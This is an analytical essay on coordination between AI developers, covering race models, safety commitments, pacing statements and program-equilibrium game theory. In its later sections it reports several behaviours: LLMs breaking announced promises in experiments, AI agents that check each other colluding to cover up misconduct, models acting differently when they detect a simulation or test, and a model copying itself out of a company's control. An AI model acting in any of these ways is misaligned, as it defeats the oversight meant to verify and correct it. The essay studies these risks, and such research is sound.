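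Rosenstock makes a similar point about commitments. The people who write a company's ethical principles may sincerely mean them, but outsiders may still learn nothing from the document about what the company will do. Two rivals could therefore have common knowledge that Alder has published a pledge while drawing opposite conclusions about whether it will slow down. A model with only one variable for "commitment" can't represent that situation. Rosenstock doesn't build a race model to show how much this omission would change the outcome.

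The table compares the models. An asterisk marks an inference that the models' authors don't draw themselves.

| Model | What the players commonly know | How far the result depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong and colleagues | Enmity, range of capabilities, scoring rule, who knows whose capability | Heavily: if each team secretly knows the other's capability, the risk changes and the weaker team can win* |
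| Race with uncertain victory, Emery-Xu and colleagues | Enmity, range of capabilities, decisiveness, who knows whose capability | Partly: public capabilities reduce risk unless the race is highly decisive |
| Voluntary commitments, Han and colleagues | Whether an agreement is in force and who has broken it | Little: committing still pays if some acceptances get lost*, but companies must be able to copy visible success |
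| *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh | Payoffs, rationality, when a rival stops | Little for rationality with two firms, since order 1 is enough*, but more with each extra firm*; long delays allow endless racing and very low trust forces it |
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh | Payoffs, both capabilities, state of safety research | Heavily at intermediate risk, where long lags prevent pacing and disagreement about safety could start a race*; little at low or high risk |
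| *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan | Payoffs, rate of monitoring, time to respond, truth of findings | Heavily with the cheapest monitoring, which fails if there is any doubt about compliance*; less with more monitoring* |

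## Are developers' safety commitments common knowledge in practice?

Developers make safety commitments in published policies, signed statements and social media posts, and many of these commitments depend on what rivals do. Such conditional commitments can allow more than one outcome, even if they are common knowledge and every developer would keep them.

### Promises with two solutions

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, each promise to slow down exactly when the other does. Both keep their word if both slow down or if both race, so the promises rule out only the outcomes in which one slows down and the other races.

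That is still useful, because neither developer can end up slowing alone and getting −2. But the developers can't tell from the promises which of the remaining outcomes to expect, and if each waits for the other to slow down first, both race forever.

Different wording can remove the bad solution. If Alder promises to slow down regardless of what Birch does, Birch's conditional promise requires Birch to slow down too. The developers could also agree on a start date. Or each could make its promise depend on the other's promise rather than its action, so that both must slow down once both have promised. This version is circular, since Alder's promise refers to Birch's, which refers back to Alder's. Computer programs can sometimes resolve such circles by reading each other's code. Companies could avoid the circle by signing a single document that takes effect once both have signed.

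A promise to slow if the rival slows also gives a developer little extra reason to slow. In the two-developer game, a rational developer that expects its rival to slow will slow anyway. The promise can still give the rival evidence that the developer sees the race as a Stag Hunt and not a Prisoner's Dilemma. Hassabis and Amodei conveyed something like this in January 2026, when they said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused. But a developer with Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs would also gain by saying this, because it gets 2 instead of 0 if its rival believes it and slows.

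### Safety policies with exceptions for rivals

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety policy that sets capability thresholds and describes the safeguards a model needs once it crosses one. The policies also contain conditions about rivals, which mostly allow the developer to do less. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) points out that Anthropic can lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a threshold without them. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave itself a similar option in 2025. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

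If every developer keeps its safeguards, none can use these exceptions, but if they all drop them, each can cite the others to justify it. So there are again two solutions, but here the developers start from the good one, and the main danger is that one of them wrongly concludes that a rival has dropped its safeguards. Suppose Alder and Birch each have a 2% chance of making this mistake in each quarter, and that whoever makes it drops its own safeguards, which the other notices and copies. Over three years, there is a 38% chance that both drop their safeguards although neither wanted to.

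OpenAI limited this risk in its April 2025 framework, where it committed to announce any such change publicly and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. If Alder and Birch both followed that rule, they could not both keep using the other's lax safeguards as an excuse, because each would have to be safer than the other. However, they would need to agree on whose safeguards are stronger.

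Mengesha mainly criticizes developers for publishing the triggers for a response but revealing much less about how they would respond. For example, current policies lack an explicit plan for a model that copies itself out of a company's control but fails to improve itself further. Mengesha concludes that there is "no common knowledge of how major actors would behave once their internal triggers fire".

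Mengesha proposes a registry, run by a public authority, in which developers, cloud companies and government agencies would file plans for a shared list of scenarios. Each plan would state what would trigger action, what the organisation would do and what resources it would commit. The authority could keep the plans from the general public, and they could still be common knowledge among the organisations that filed them, as long as each knew that the others could read them. If two developers each planned to slow down if the other did, both slowing and neither slowing would still be consistent with their plans, but an official who read both plans could notice that each developer was waiting for the other. Mengesha accepts that organisations might file plans they can't or won't carry out, and suggests they post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act.

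Some of the evidence for the proposal is indirect. Mengesha cites climate cooperation experiments in which people stopped cooperating when they were unsure where a catastrophic threshold lay. A registry of responses would not remove that uncertainty, because it is about the danger itself.

### Words, meaning, intention and compliance

To rely on a commitment by Birch, Alder needs to know what Birch has promised, what Birch means by it, whether Birch intends to keep it, and whether Birch will comply. Small doubts about each add up. Suppose Alder is 90% sure that it heard the promise correctly and, if it did, 90% sure that it understands the promise as Birch does, and so on for intention and compliance. If Birch will race unless all four conditions hold, Alder should put the chance that Birch slows at 0.9⁴, or about 66%. That is just under the 2/3 that Alder requires, so Alder races.

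If Birch publishes the promise, Alder can be almost certain what it says. The probability rises to 0.9³, or about 73%, and slowing becomes worthwhile, with an expected payoff of about 0.19. Publication can therefore change Alder's decision, but only if Alder is already fairly confident about the other three. If Birch's promise is conditional on Alder slowing, Birch must be similarly confident in Alder, and each must expect the other to be confident.

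### The July statement by employees

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. The 1,386 signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination.

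The open letter from employees of frontier AI companies probably became common knowledge, at least approximately. Its text and signatories are on a public website, and the official accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic posted messages of support, as Fist and Khan report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*. Each company could therefore see that the other knew of the letter, and could expect the other to see that it knew too. Employees who wanted coordination also learned how many people at rival companies agreed with them. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, took the list of names as strong evidence that support was greater than it had seemed.

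The signatories did not promise to slow down, though, or ask anyone else to do so yet. They also wrote that every company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. In terms of the two-developer game, they made public that many people at both companies want the option of slowing down together but don't expect either company to go first. That gives Alder little reason to raise its estimate of the probability that Birch will slow down.

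Mowshowitz praises the wording for letting people sign whether or not they thought the time to intervene had come. A signature is therefore weaker evidence of what each person believes. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI signed without knowing what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

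The two-developer game treats Alder as a single decision-maker, but a company's board can decline to do something that a thousand of its employees agree on. Even a chief executive's signature is only partial evidence of what the company will do.

### The September endorsements

Chief executives went further on Saturday 12 September. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that at 10 a.m. Eastern time Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argued that companies must improve their models more slowly. An hour later Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, quoted the essay and wrote "Dario is right." At 12:30 p.m. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that he agreed on the need to pace the frontier. At 7 p.m. Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

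Anyone could read these posts, unlike the private messages in the electronic mail game, and everyone who replied to the essay showed that they knew of it. The words could therefore become nearly common knowledge within a day, without a chain of confirmations.

Their meaning was much less clear. Amodei wrote that pacing means taking adequate time to make models safe and letting outside evaluators confirm this, not halting training or technical progress. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* reports Altman saying that progress would remain rapid but should be slower than it otherwise could be. A rival can't easily check such a promise, because it depends on how fast OpenAI would have gone otherwise. If Alder planned to release a model after five months and takes seven, it has slowed down. But Birch never knew of the plan, so it sees only a release after seven months.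 Musk's three words don't define pacing. Measurement is also a problem, because the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in Schneider, Lambert and Sun's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier.

Developers' intentions are also hard to infer from their endorsements. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms it didn't choose. If so, even developers with no intention of slowing would have had a reason to join in. Suppose Alder initially thinks there is a 50% chance that Birch intends to slow. A developer that intends to slow would endorse pacing with probability 0.95, and one that doesn't would endorse it with probability 0.7. An endorsement then raises Alder's estimate to only 58%. If the insincere developer's probability of endorsing were instead 0.3, because endorsing had significant downsides, the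 estimate would rise to 76%.

Altman did announce a potentially costly decision, saying that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. This is better evidence than a post, although a company can have other reasons to delay a share offering. David Sacks, a former Trump official, proposed a stricter test by challenging OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that they had only been seeking favourable regulation or an advantage in the election. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had raised a similar doubt about an earlier Anthropic report, arguing in *No, Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI development* that the company wanted people to discuss an option it had no plans to use.

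Amodei's plan is partly conditional. Anthropic committed to the first step, admitting outside evaluators. The second step, setting common safety standards and limiting the rate of progress in democratic countries, requires companies to coordinate, and some forms of coordination need government support for legal reasons. The third requires coordination with governments such as China's. Amodei also wrote that US companies can slow down only as much as their lead over Chinese companies allows. Even if two US developers trusted each other completely, they could disagree about the size of that lead, and so about how long a joint slowdown would be worthwhile.

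### Statements signed together

When developers issue separate statements, each chooses its own words and must find out whether the others have read its statement. A joint statement has one text, and each developer knows that the others have approved it. If they negotiated the wording, they may also have learned what each means by it, although they could have settled on vague language because they disagreed.

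On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six technology executives: Amodei, Musk, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of the process. They declared themselves committed to this whether or not the law required it, according to the text quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*. Because no company made its promise depend on the others, the accord doesn't have the two solutions that paired conditional promises have.

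The accord does less to make clear what the commitments mean and whether companies are complying with them. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it doesn't establish a common auditor or specify a testing method, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. It also isn't legally enforceable. Several other executives, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella, attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The signing made clear to everyone who had joined. The companies promised controls and audits but said nothing about how fast they would develop AI.

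Anthropic and OpenAI made a more precise commitment in December, in their *Joint statement from OpenAI and Anthropic on recent advances in cryptography*. Each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they would move their own systems to safer standards by the first half of 2027, and critical systems sooner. The two companies rarely issue joint statements, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026).

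This commitment specifies a deadline and an existing set of standards, so the companies have little room to interpret it differently. Outsiders can also check part of it, because a server reveals which encryption it supports when someone connects. The developers probably come close to common knowledge of the commitment, but they don't need it to follow through, because each company benefits from protecting its own systems whatever the other does.

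The two companies may need it more for the other part of the statement, where they say they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. If one published its methods, the other's silence would achieve much less. The statement makes it public that both are holding back, but readers can't tell from it how similar their discoveries are or how long each company has known.

### What evaluators know and rivals don't

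Amodei presents embedded evaluators as the way to verify pacing commitments. The evaluators would have access similar to employees', including offices, badges and company laptops. They would check whether a company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished models. Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. In November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators.

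An evaluator can know that Alder is complying with its safety commitments without Birch knowing it. If the evaluator tells Birch privately, Birch knows, but Alder doesn't know that Birch knows. The findings can become common knowledge only if the evaluator publishes them or reports them to both developers under a procedure that both know about.

Even a published report may leave out the evidence behind it. Suppose the evaluator publishes its conclusion about Alder, but Alder redacts the evidence because it would help other developers speed up. Birch then knows that the evidence exists but can't judge it. The two may still be able to coordinate, because Birch needs to know reliably whether Alder is slowing but doesn't need to see its research. Redaction can even help by keeping useful methods from a rival that is trying to catch up. But Birch then has to trust the evaluator, and it matters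 who chooses what to remove.

Suppose Birch thinks there is an 80% chance that Alder is complying. A complying Alder would still withhold the evaluator's verdict 20% of the time to protect trade secrets, while a cheating Alder would always withhold it. If Birch sees no verdict, its estimate falls to 44%, and Birch races. An agreement could avoid this by allowing companies to redact evidence but never the verdict.

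It would help if one evaluator worked inside both companies, because it could tell both at once that both were complying, much like the mediator in the variant of the mail game. Schneider and colleagues describe the evaluator METR as having a monopoly on trust, which would make it a natural candidate. However, a mistake by a single evaluator would mislead everyone. If Alder and Birch instead hired different evaluators with different methods, as the White House accord allows, neither could be sure the two reports meant the same thing.

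Critics also question the evaluators' independence. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told the Associated Press that independent audits would remain voluntary and company-controlled until the companies decided on their measures and made them public. An evaluation gives rivals less assurance if the company can end the evaluator's access.

Developers can also examine each other's models directly. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's systems, as The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* describes. Each company learned firsthand how the other's released models behaved, and publication let each see what the other had found. Developers can use such tests to learn whether a finished model is safe, but not how fast a rival is building the next one.

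### What the law makes public

Publication laws most directly address whether the wording of developers' safety commitments is common knowledge. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* describes a proposed federal law that would build on both by requiring model reports and reports on the risks of internal use, with provisions for redactions.

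Under these laws, Birch knows that Alder has to publish a framework, and Alder knows that Birch knows this, so each can expect the other to look for its framework. But each developer writes its own framework, and two developers can use the same words for different safeguards. Incident reports under SB 53 go to a state office, so a rival may never learn what they contain.

SB 53 also requires developers to comply with their own frameworks, which gives rivals some reason to believe they will. But if a framework allows the developer to lower its safeguards when a rival does, doing so doesn't break the law. The fines are also small. Under the RAISE Act, the maximum for a first violation is $1 million, at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any developer the law covers. A fine can make slowing risk-dominant in the two-developer game only if it exceeds the whole gain from slowing together, and a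 $1 million fine is probably far smaller than that.

### Should a developer slow down first?

The writer Scott Alexander and the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving have debated whether developers should pause on their own or only if others do. Alexander criticises a position he calls "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (SURA). He defines it, as quoted in a reply by Mowshowitz, as the view that companies worried about AI's dangers must stop even if they expect the race to continue without them. Alexander supports a coordinated global pause but thinks it will probably not happen. If it does not, he argues, it would be harmful for the people most concerned about safety to have already left the race.

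Alexander had complained earlier that people confuse the two kinds of pause. In his dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter proposes that the United States and China both pause, and an opponent keeps objecting that China would race ahead. The supporter admits that China might agree to a pause and then secretly break it, but can't get the opponent to discuss that problem.

Mowshowitz replies that anyone building something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop, and that people who resign from AI companies in protest do raise the alarm. This disagreement is partly about payoffs. If racing alongside a rival is disastrous, so that the payoff when both race is −3 instead of 0, Alder does better by slowing even if Birch races, because it gets −2. Slowing is then best whatever Birch does, so Alder doesn't need to know anything about Birch. With the original payoffs,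 Alder should slow on its own only if it expects Birch to follow.

Irving argues that a conditional pause requires developers to act on ambiguous evidence about each other. Anthropic made a related point in a June 2026 report. Hahn's *Anthropic's call for AI development pause deserves attention* quotes the company's warning that AI training is "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that the incentive to defect quietly is "enormous". Hahn adds that the report didn't specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

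A developer that waited for certainty would never pause. In the two-developer game, if the evidence makes it 80% likely that Birch will slow, Alder's expected payoff from slowing is 0.4, and it should slow without waiting for more evidence. But Alder also has to consider how confident Birch must be before it slows. Suppose there is an 80% chance that Birch's evidence will make it at least two-thirds confident that Alder will slow, but only a 50% chance that it will make Birch 95% confident. Alder should slow if two-thirds is enough for Birch, but race if Birch's board insists on 95%. Each developer therefore needs some idea of how much evidence the other requires, as well as what the other has promised.

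A short, reversible slowdown is a compromise between stopping alone and waiting. Suppose Alder slows for the first month of a possible 36-month slowdown and returns to racing if Birch hasn't followed by the end of that month. Payoffs build up evenly over the 36 months. If Birch follows, Alder gets 33/36, or about 0.92. If Birch doesn't, Alder loses 2/36, or about 0.06. The trial is worthwhile if the chance that Birch will follow is at least 6%.

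This calculation assumes that Alder can tell after a month whether Birch has slowed. If Birch would have a 30% chance of hiding continued racing for all 36 months, the trial is worthwhile only if Birch is at least 41% likely to actually slow down.

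## Can AI agents know each other's commitments by reading code or exchanging promises?

Companies have to infer each other's plans from statements and conduct, but a computer program's code determines what it will do. If two AI agents can read each other's code before they act, each can make its action depend on what the other's code will do. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz developed this idea in 2004. In his version of a game, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action, and each program receives the other's code before it outputs an action. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player would gain by submitting a different one.

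Suppose Alder and Birch each submit a program that will either slow or race. The payoffs are those of the Prisoner's Dilemma version of their game, where a developer gets 2 by racing against a rival that has slowed. Each developer would do best to race if the programs couldn't read each other, but if they can, there are at least three ways for both to slow.

### Comparing code

Tennenholtz's program slows if the other program's code is identical to its own, and races otherwise. If both developers submit it, both slow and get 1 each. If Birch submits anything else, Alder's program races, so Birch gets at most 0. It is therefore a program equilibrium for both developers to submit this program.

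Each program only compares two texts, so it doesn't have to predict what the other will do, what the other predicts, and so on. But the developers have to agree on the exact text in advance. If Birch renames one variable, both programs race, even though Birch's program otherwise works the same way.

### Proving that the other program will slow

Mihály Bárász and colleagues (2014) found that programs with different code can cooperate by proving things about each other. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which the proofs have a maximum length. Alder's program searches for a proof that Birch's program will slow when it faces Alder's. It slows if it finds one and races otherwise.

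If Birch submits the same kind of program, the two programs seem stuck. Alder's program slows only if it can prove that Birch's slows, which depends on whether Birch's can prove that Alder's slows, and so on, and no finite proof could contain every step.

A theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 avoids the regress. Löb showed that whenever a standard mathematical system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P.

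Let P be the sentence "both programs slow". If P had a short enough proof, both programs would find it and slow, so P would be true. This argument can be written as a proof in the system, so the system can prove that if P is provable, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove P. If the maximum proof length is large enough, both programs find a proof and slow. A single finite proof replaces the endless chain, much as the fixed-point definition of common knowledge replaces an endless list.

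This program never slows alone, because it slows only after proving that the other will slow, and the system proves only true statements. A program could instead race only if it can prove that the other will race. Two copies of it both race, even though this rule might seem more cooperative, because Löb's theorem now applies to the sentence "both programs race". The table shows what each pair of the four programs does if the maximum length is large enough, with the action of the program on the left listed first.

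| | Always slows | Always races | Slows only with proof that the other slows | Races only with proof that the other races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always slows | Slow, slow | Slow, race | Slow, slow | Slow, slow |
| Always races | Race, slow | Race, race | Race, race | Race, race |
| Slows only with proof that the other slows | Slow, slow | Race, race | Slow, slow | Race, slow |
| Races only with proof that the other races | Slow, slow | Race, race | Slow, race | Race, race |

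Duclaux and colleagues were the first to work out what happens when the two proof-searching programs meet. Swapping "slow" and "race" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The same swap turns each program into the other, so they must take opposite actions. The program that needs a proof of slowing never slows alone, so it races and the other slows.

A program may be unable to work out in time what another program will do, even if it can read all of the other's code. Suppose Birch's program searches for a proof that it is facing one particular rival program, and slows if the search fails. Against Alder's program the search will fail, so Birch's program will slow. Alder's program will slow in return only if it can prove that Birch's search fails, and this proof might be longer than the limit set for Alder's program. Whether a short enough proof exists depends on an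 open problem in mathematics.

### Simulating the other program

Alder's program could instead simulate Birch's program and copy its action. If Birch's program does the same, each simulation starts another and neither program ever finishes. Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2019) solves this problem by adding randomness. With a small probability, say 5%, the program slows without simulating the other. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's action.

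When two copies meet, each simulation has a 5% chance of ending the chain, so the chain averages 20 programs, counting the first. The last program slows, the one before it copies that choice, and so on back to the start, so both developers' programs always slow.

A program that always races would meet a rival that slows 5% of the time, so it would get 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 on average instead of 1. With these payoffs, both developers submitting Oesterheld's program is an equilibrium as long as the chance of slowing outright is at most 1/2.

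The random step also determines whether the programs cooperate. Two programs that follow the rule "slow if the other would slow" could both slow or both race, as could two companies that exchange conditional promises. Two copies of Oesterheld's program both slow because each slows when it stops simulating. If the program instead had a 5% chance of racing outright, two copies would always race.

### What the developers must still know

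Reading code can greatly reduce what a developer needs to know about its rival. In the original two-developer game, where racing always yields 0, Alder would normally need to be at least 2/3 sure that Birch will slow before slowing itself. But if Alder submits the program that slows only if it finds a proof that Birch will slow, it gets 1 when both slow and 0 when it races. It can't do worse than racing, whatever Birch submits, so it doesn't need any particular belief about Birch's choice.

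This assumes that the code a developer shows is the code that runs, and that each program can read the other's code. Both assumptions are part of the rules of the game, so they are common knowledge in the models. Duclaux and colleagues also assume common knowledge of which programs the players are allowed to submit.

Being fairly confident that Birch is honest about its code is not enough for Alder. With the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, suppose there is a 10% chance that Birch would cheat by showing the proof-searching program but running one that races. If an honest Birch would certainly submit the proof-searching program, then slowing after reading that code gives Alder's program an expected payoff of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7.

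But an honest Birch might worry that Alder is a cheat, and submit a program that always races. Suppose an honest Birch would submit the proof-searching program only 20% of the time. If Alder sees that program, it should then put the chance that Birch is honest at 0.18/0.28, or about 64%. This is below 2/3, so Alder would do better to submit a program that always races. Alder's choice therefore depends on whether Birch trusts Alder's code, as well as on whether Alder trusts Birch's. Small doubts don't matter here, though, because it is enough if an honest Birch would submit the proof-searching program at least about 22% of the time.

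### When programs see only part of each other's code

Real agents may know only that they come from the same company, or how the other agent answered some test questions. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a probability distribution over the programs it might be facing. A program cooperates if it assigns enough probability to programs that it would cooperate with, and the required probability is its level of caution.

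Researchers worked out the equilibria for eight Prisoner's Dilemma programs at different levels of transparency, and simulated populations in which successful programs spread. Transparency is the share of the uncertainty about the other program's identity that the available information removes. At each level of caution, full cooperation was possible only above a threshold of transparency. Every simulated population reached full cooperation above that threshold, even though mutual defection was still an equilibrium there, and none did below it.

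In the version where programs with similar behaviour are hard to tell apart, cautious programs needed much more transparency. The lowest sufficient transparency was 14% if they required a probability of at least 0.5, 48% if they required 0.8, and 100% if they required certainty. These figures depend on the choice of eight programs and on an assumption about which proofs are short enough to find. Under the opposite assumption, cooperation still emerged at high transparency, but without a single threshold.

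The partly informed program that searches for proofs also allows for its own uncertainty about a rival but ignores the rival's uncertainty about it. To decide whether a possible rival would cooperate, the program considers what that rival would do if the rival knew for certain which program it was facing. The rival may be just as uncertain as the program is. In the electronic mail game, the failure to coordinate starts with this kind of uncertainty.

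Transparency can also be one-sided. Suppose Alder can read Birch's code, but Birch can't detect any change in Alder's. Alder can then replace a program that slows with one that races, and Birch's program will respond just as before. Duclaux and colleagues prove that in any equilibrium without randomisation, Alder's action must be its best reply to Birch's action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means Alder races, and so Birch does too.

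In the original two-developer game, slowing is the best reply to slowing, so one-sided transparency doesn't prevent both from slowing. It may even help, because Birch could submit a program that always slows, which would work like an irrevocable pledge.

Cooperation between AI agents isn't always desirable. If a company uses two agents to check each other's work, they might cooperate by covering up each other's misconduct. Duclaux and colleagues are most concerned about this kind of cooperation, and suggest that designers may need to limit what such agents can learn about each other.

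### Knowing that the other knows your strategy

If Birch secretly obtains Alder's code, Birch knows Alder's strategy but Alder doesn't know this. Many logics of strategic reasoning can't represent such a case because they assume either that agents know nothing of each other's strategies or that all strategies are common knowledge. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (Sierra Miranda and Studer, 2025) represents such cases by listing who knows whose strategy. One entry might be that Birch knows Alder's strategy, and another that Alder knows that Birch knows it. A strategy is common knowledge when the list contains every such entry, of any length.

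They illustrate the difference with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. In a simplified version, the players must play a 1 before a 2. Ann sees that Bob has a 1 and Carol has a 2, and can give only one hint. If she tells Carol about the 2, Bob can infer that he has a 1, provided he knows that Ann would hint to Carol only in that case. Bob then plays his 1 and Carol plays her 2, so one hint leads to two good moves. Bob needs to know Ann's strategy, but Ann can count on her hint working only if she knows that he does.

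Sierra Miranda and Studer also consider two agents that start with the numbers 0 and 1, tell each other their numbers, and must agree on one of them. The first agent always picks the smaller number but doesn't announce its choice. They prove that its choice is common knowledge exactly when its strategy is. They conclude that the task requires common knowledge of strategies, but this follows largely from their definition of agreement, which requires the chosen number to be common knowledge. If the agents only had to output the same number, it would be enough for the second to know the first one's strategy and follow it.

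The logic doesn't explain how agents come to know strategies. If Alder and Birch both read the two programs from a shared record, and each knows that the other is reading it, the strategies could become common knowledge, provided each agent understands what it reads.

### Why a neural network is harder to read than a short program

The programs described so far are a few lines long, and each has an explicit rule for when to slow. A language model's behaviour depends mainly on its weights, billions of numbers that its developers set by training rather than by writing rules. No one can point to the weight that makes the model slow when its rival does, because each output is calculated from a huge number of weights together. The same model can also behave very differently depending on its instructions, its memory and the random choices made as it produces text.

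Comparing code is the easiest of the three methods to adapt, since two agents can check that their weights are identical without understanding them. They would also have to compare their instructions and memories, and even a little extra training of one model would make its weights different from the other's.

An agent can simulate its rival if it can run a copy of it, but the copy may behave differently if it can tell that it is in a simulation. Duclaux and colleagues make the more general point that a test can deter cheating only if the agent can't distinguish the test from the real interaction.

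Proof is the least promising method. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, considers it hopeless in practice to prove how an arbitrary program written by an adversary will behave, and a neural network is much harder to analyse than most programs. Duclaux and colleagues hope that researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks will find features that other agents can use to predict a model's behaviour.

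An AI agent could avoid the problem by writing a short program and letting that program act for it. The other agent would then have to understand only the program, as long as the first agent couldn't override it.

### Language models that read each other's strategies

Reading arbitrary programs has been difficult in practice. Glass recounts an open tournament in 2013 in which each program received its opponent's code. The top three programs ignored the code and played randomly.

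Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can do better. They asked 12 models, including GPT-4.1, o4-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2, to read the code of 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predict whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with the strategies' names hidden and 84% with every name in the code scrambled. Models were less accurate on programs that made random choices.

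Kimi K2 agents then wrote programs to play against each other. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive when it helped. Each pair wrote ten successive programs, and before writing a new one, each agent saw the other's previous program and the results.

Agents told to deceive earned little more than their opponents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents moved towards simple strategies such as copying the opponent's last move. Their programs analysed the opponent's code most in the first of the ten games and much less afterwards, when they relied more on the history of play.

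This experiment tests cooperation between agents with readable programs, but it does not test common knowledge. The researchers ran the programs themselves, so nobody could show one program and run another. Each agent wrote its program without seeing the one it would face, so the opposing program could see the agent's commitment, but the agent that wrote the opposing program could not.

Agents can also describe their strategies in plain language. In Glass's experiment, a player sees the other player's written strategy, then either shares some money equally or keeps it all. Claude Opus 4.6 read both strategies and decided what the first one required. Conditional strategies, such as sharing with cooperators but not with exploiters, generally did better than always sharing or always keeping the money.

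One strategy was to share exactly when the other player would share. When both players used it, they could follow the rule by both sharing or by both keeping the money, and Claude chose sharing. A single interpreter can therefore settle what a conditional promise means, but players who rely on it need to know how it will resolve such cases. The experiment didn't test whether they would know this, because Claude made all the decisions.

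### Promises that language models don't keep

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how often language models keep public promises. The researchers used six games with groups of three to five players and nine models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-v3.2, Llama-3.3-70B and two sizes of Qwen3. In each scenario, they told one model what it and the other players had publicly announced, then asked for its actual choice.

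On average, the models broke their promises in 56.6% of scenarios, ranging from 29.4% for the smaller Qwen3 model to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. They did so 72.9% of the time when they could gain without hurting the group, and 38.4% of the time when their gain would come at the group's expense. In their written reasoning, most of the models usually showed little or no awareness that they were breaking a promise.

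But the researchers assigned every one of these promises so that all nine models would face the same choices, and they told each model to maximise its final payout. A model might be more likely to keep a promise it had chosen to make.

The study measures promise-keeping, not common knowledge. It assumes that the payoffs are common knowledge and tells the model about every announcement, but it doesn't vary or measure what the model thinks the others know. Even if Birch's promise were common knowledge, Alder would race if it expected Birch to keep the promise at the study's average rate of 43.4%, which is well below 2/3. The rate might be higher in the original two-developer game, where a developer can't gain by breaking a promise to slow if its rival slows too.

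### Stag hunts with false reports

Messages are more useful when the players already want to coordinate, as in a Stag Hunt. In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) studied Stag Hunts in which some reports were false. They tested DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 5.0, GLM-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.2, Kimi K2.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, and every player in a group used the same model.

The main version had five players, and at least three had to hunt the stag for the hunt to succeed. Successful stag hunters got 4 each, unsuccessful ones got 0, and anyone who hunted a hare got 2. The players chose in turn after reading reports of the earlier choices. The software secretly reversed some players' choices, so both the report and the action that counted were the opposite of what the model had chosen. The other players didn't know this could happen.

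| Share of players whose choices the software reversed | Hunts that would have succeeded with the original choices | Hunts that actually succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97% | 97% |
| 80% | 78% | 12% |

Most of the collapse therefore came directly from the reversed actions, not from players who lost confidence and stopped cooperating. But the models did respond to the reports, and were more likely to hunt the stag when more of the earlier reports described others doing so.

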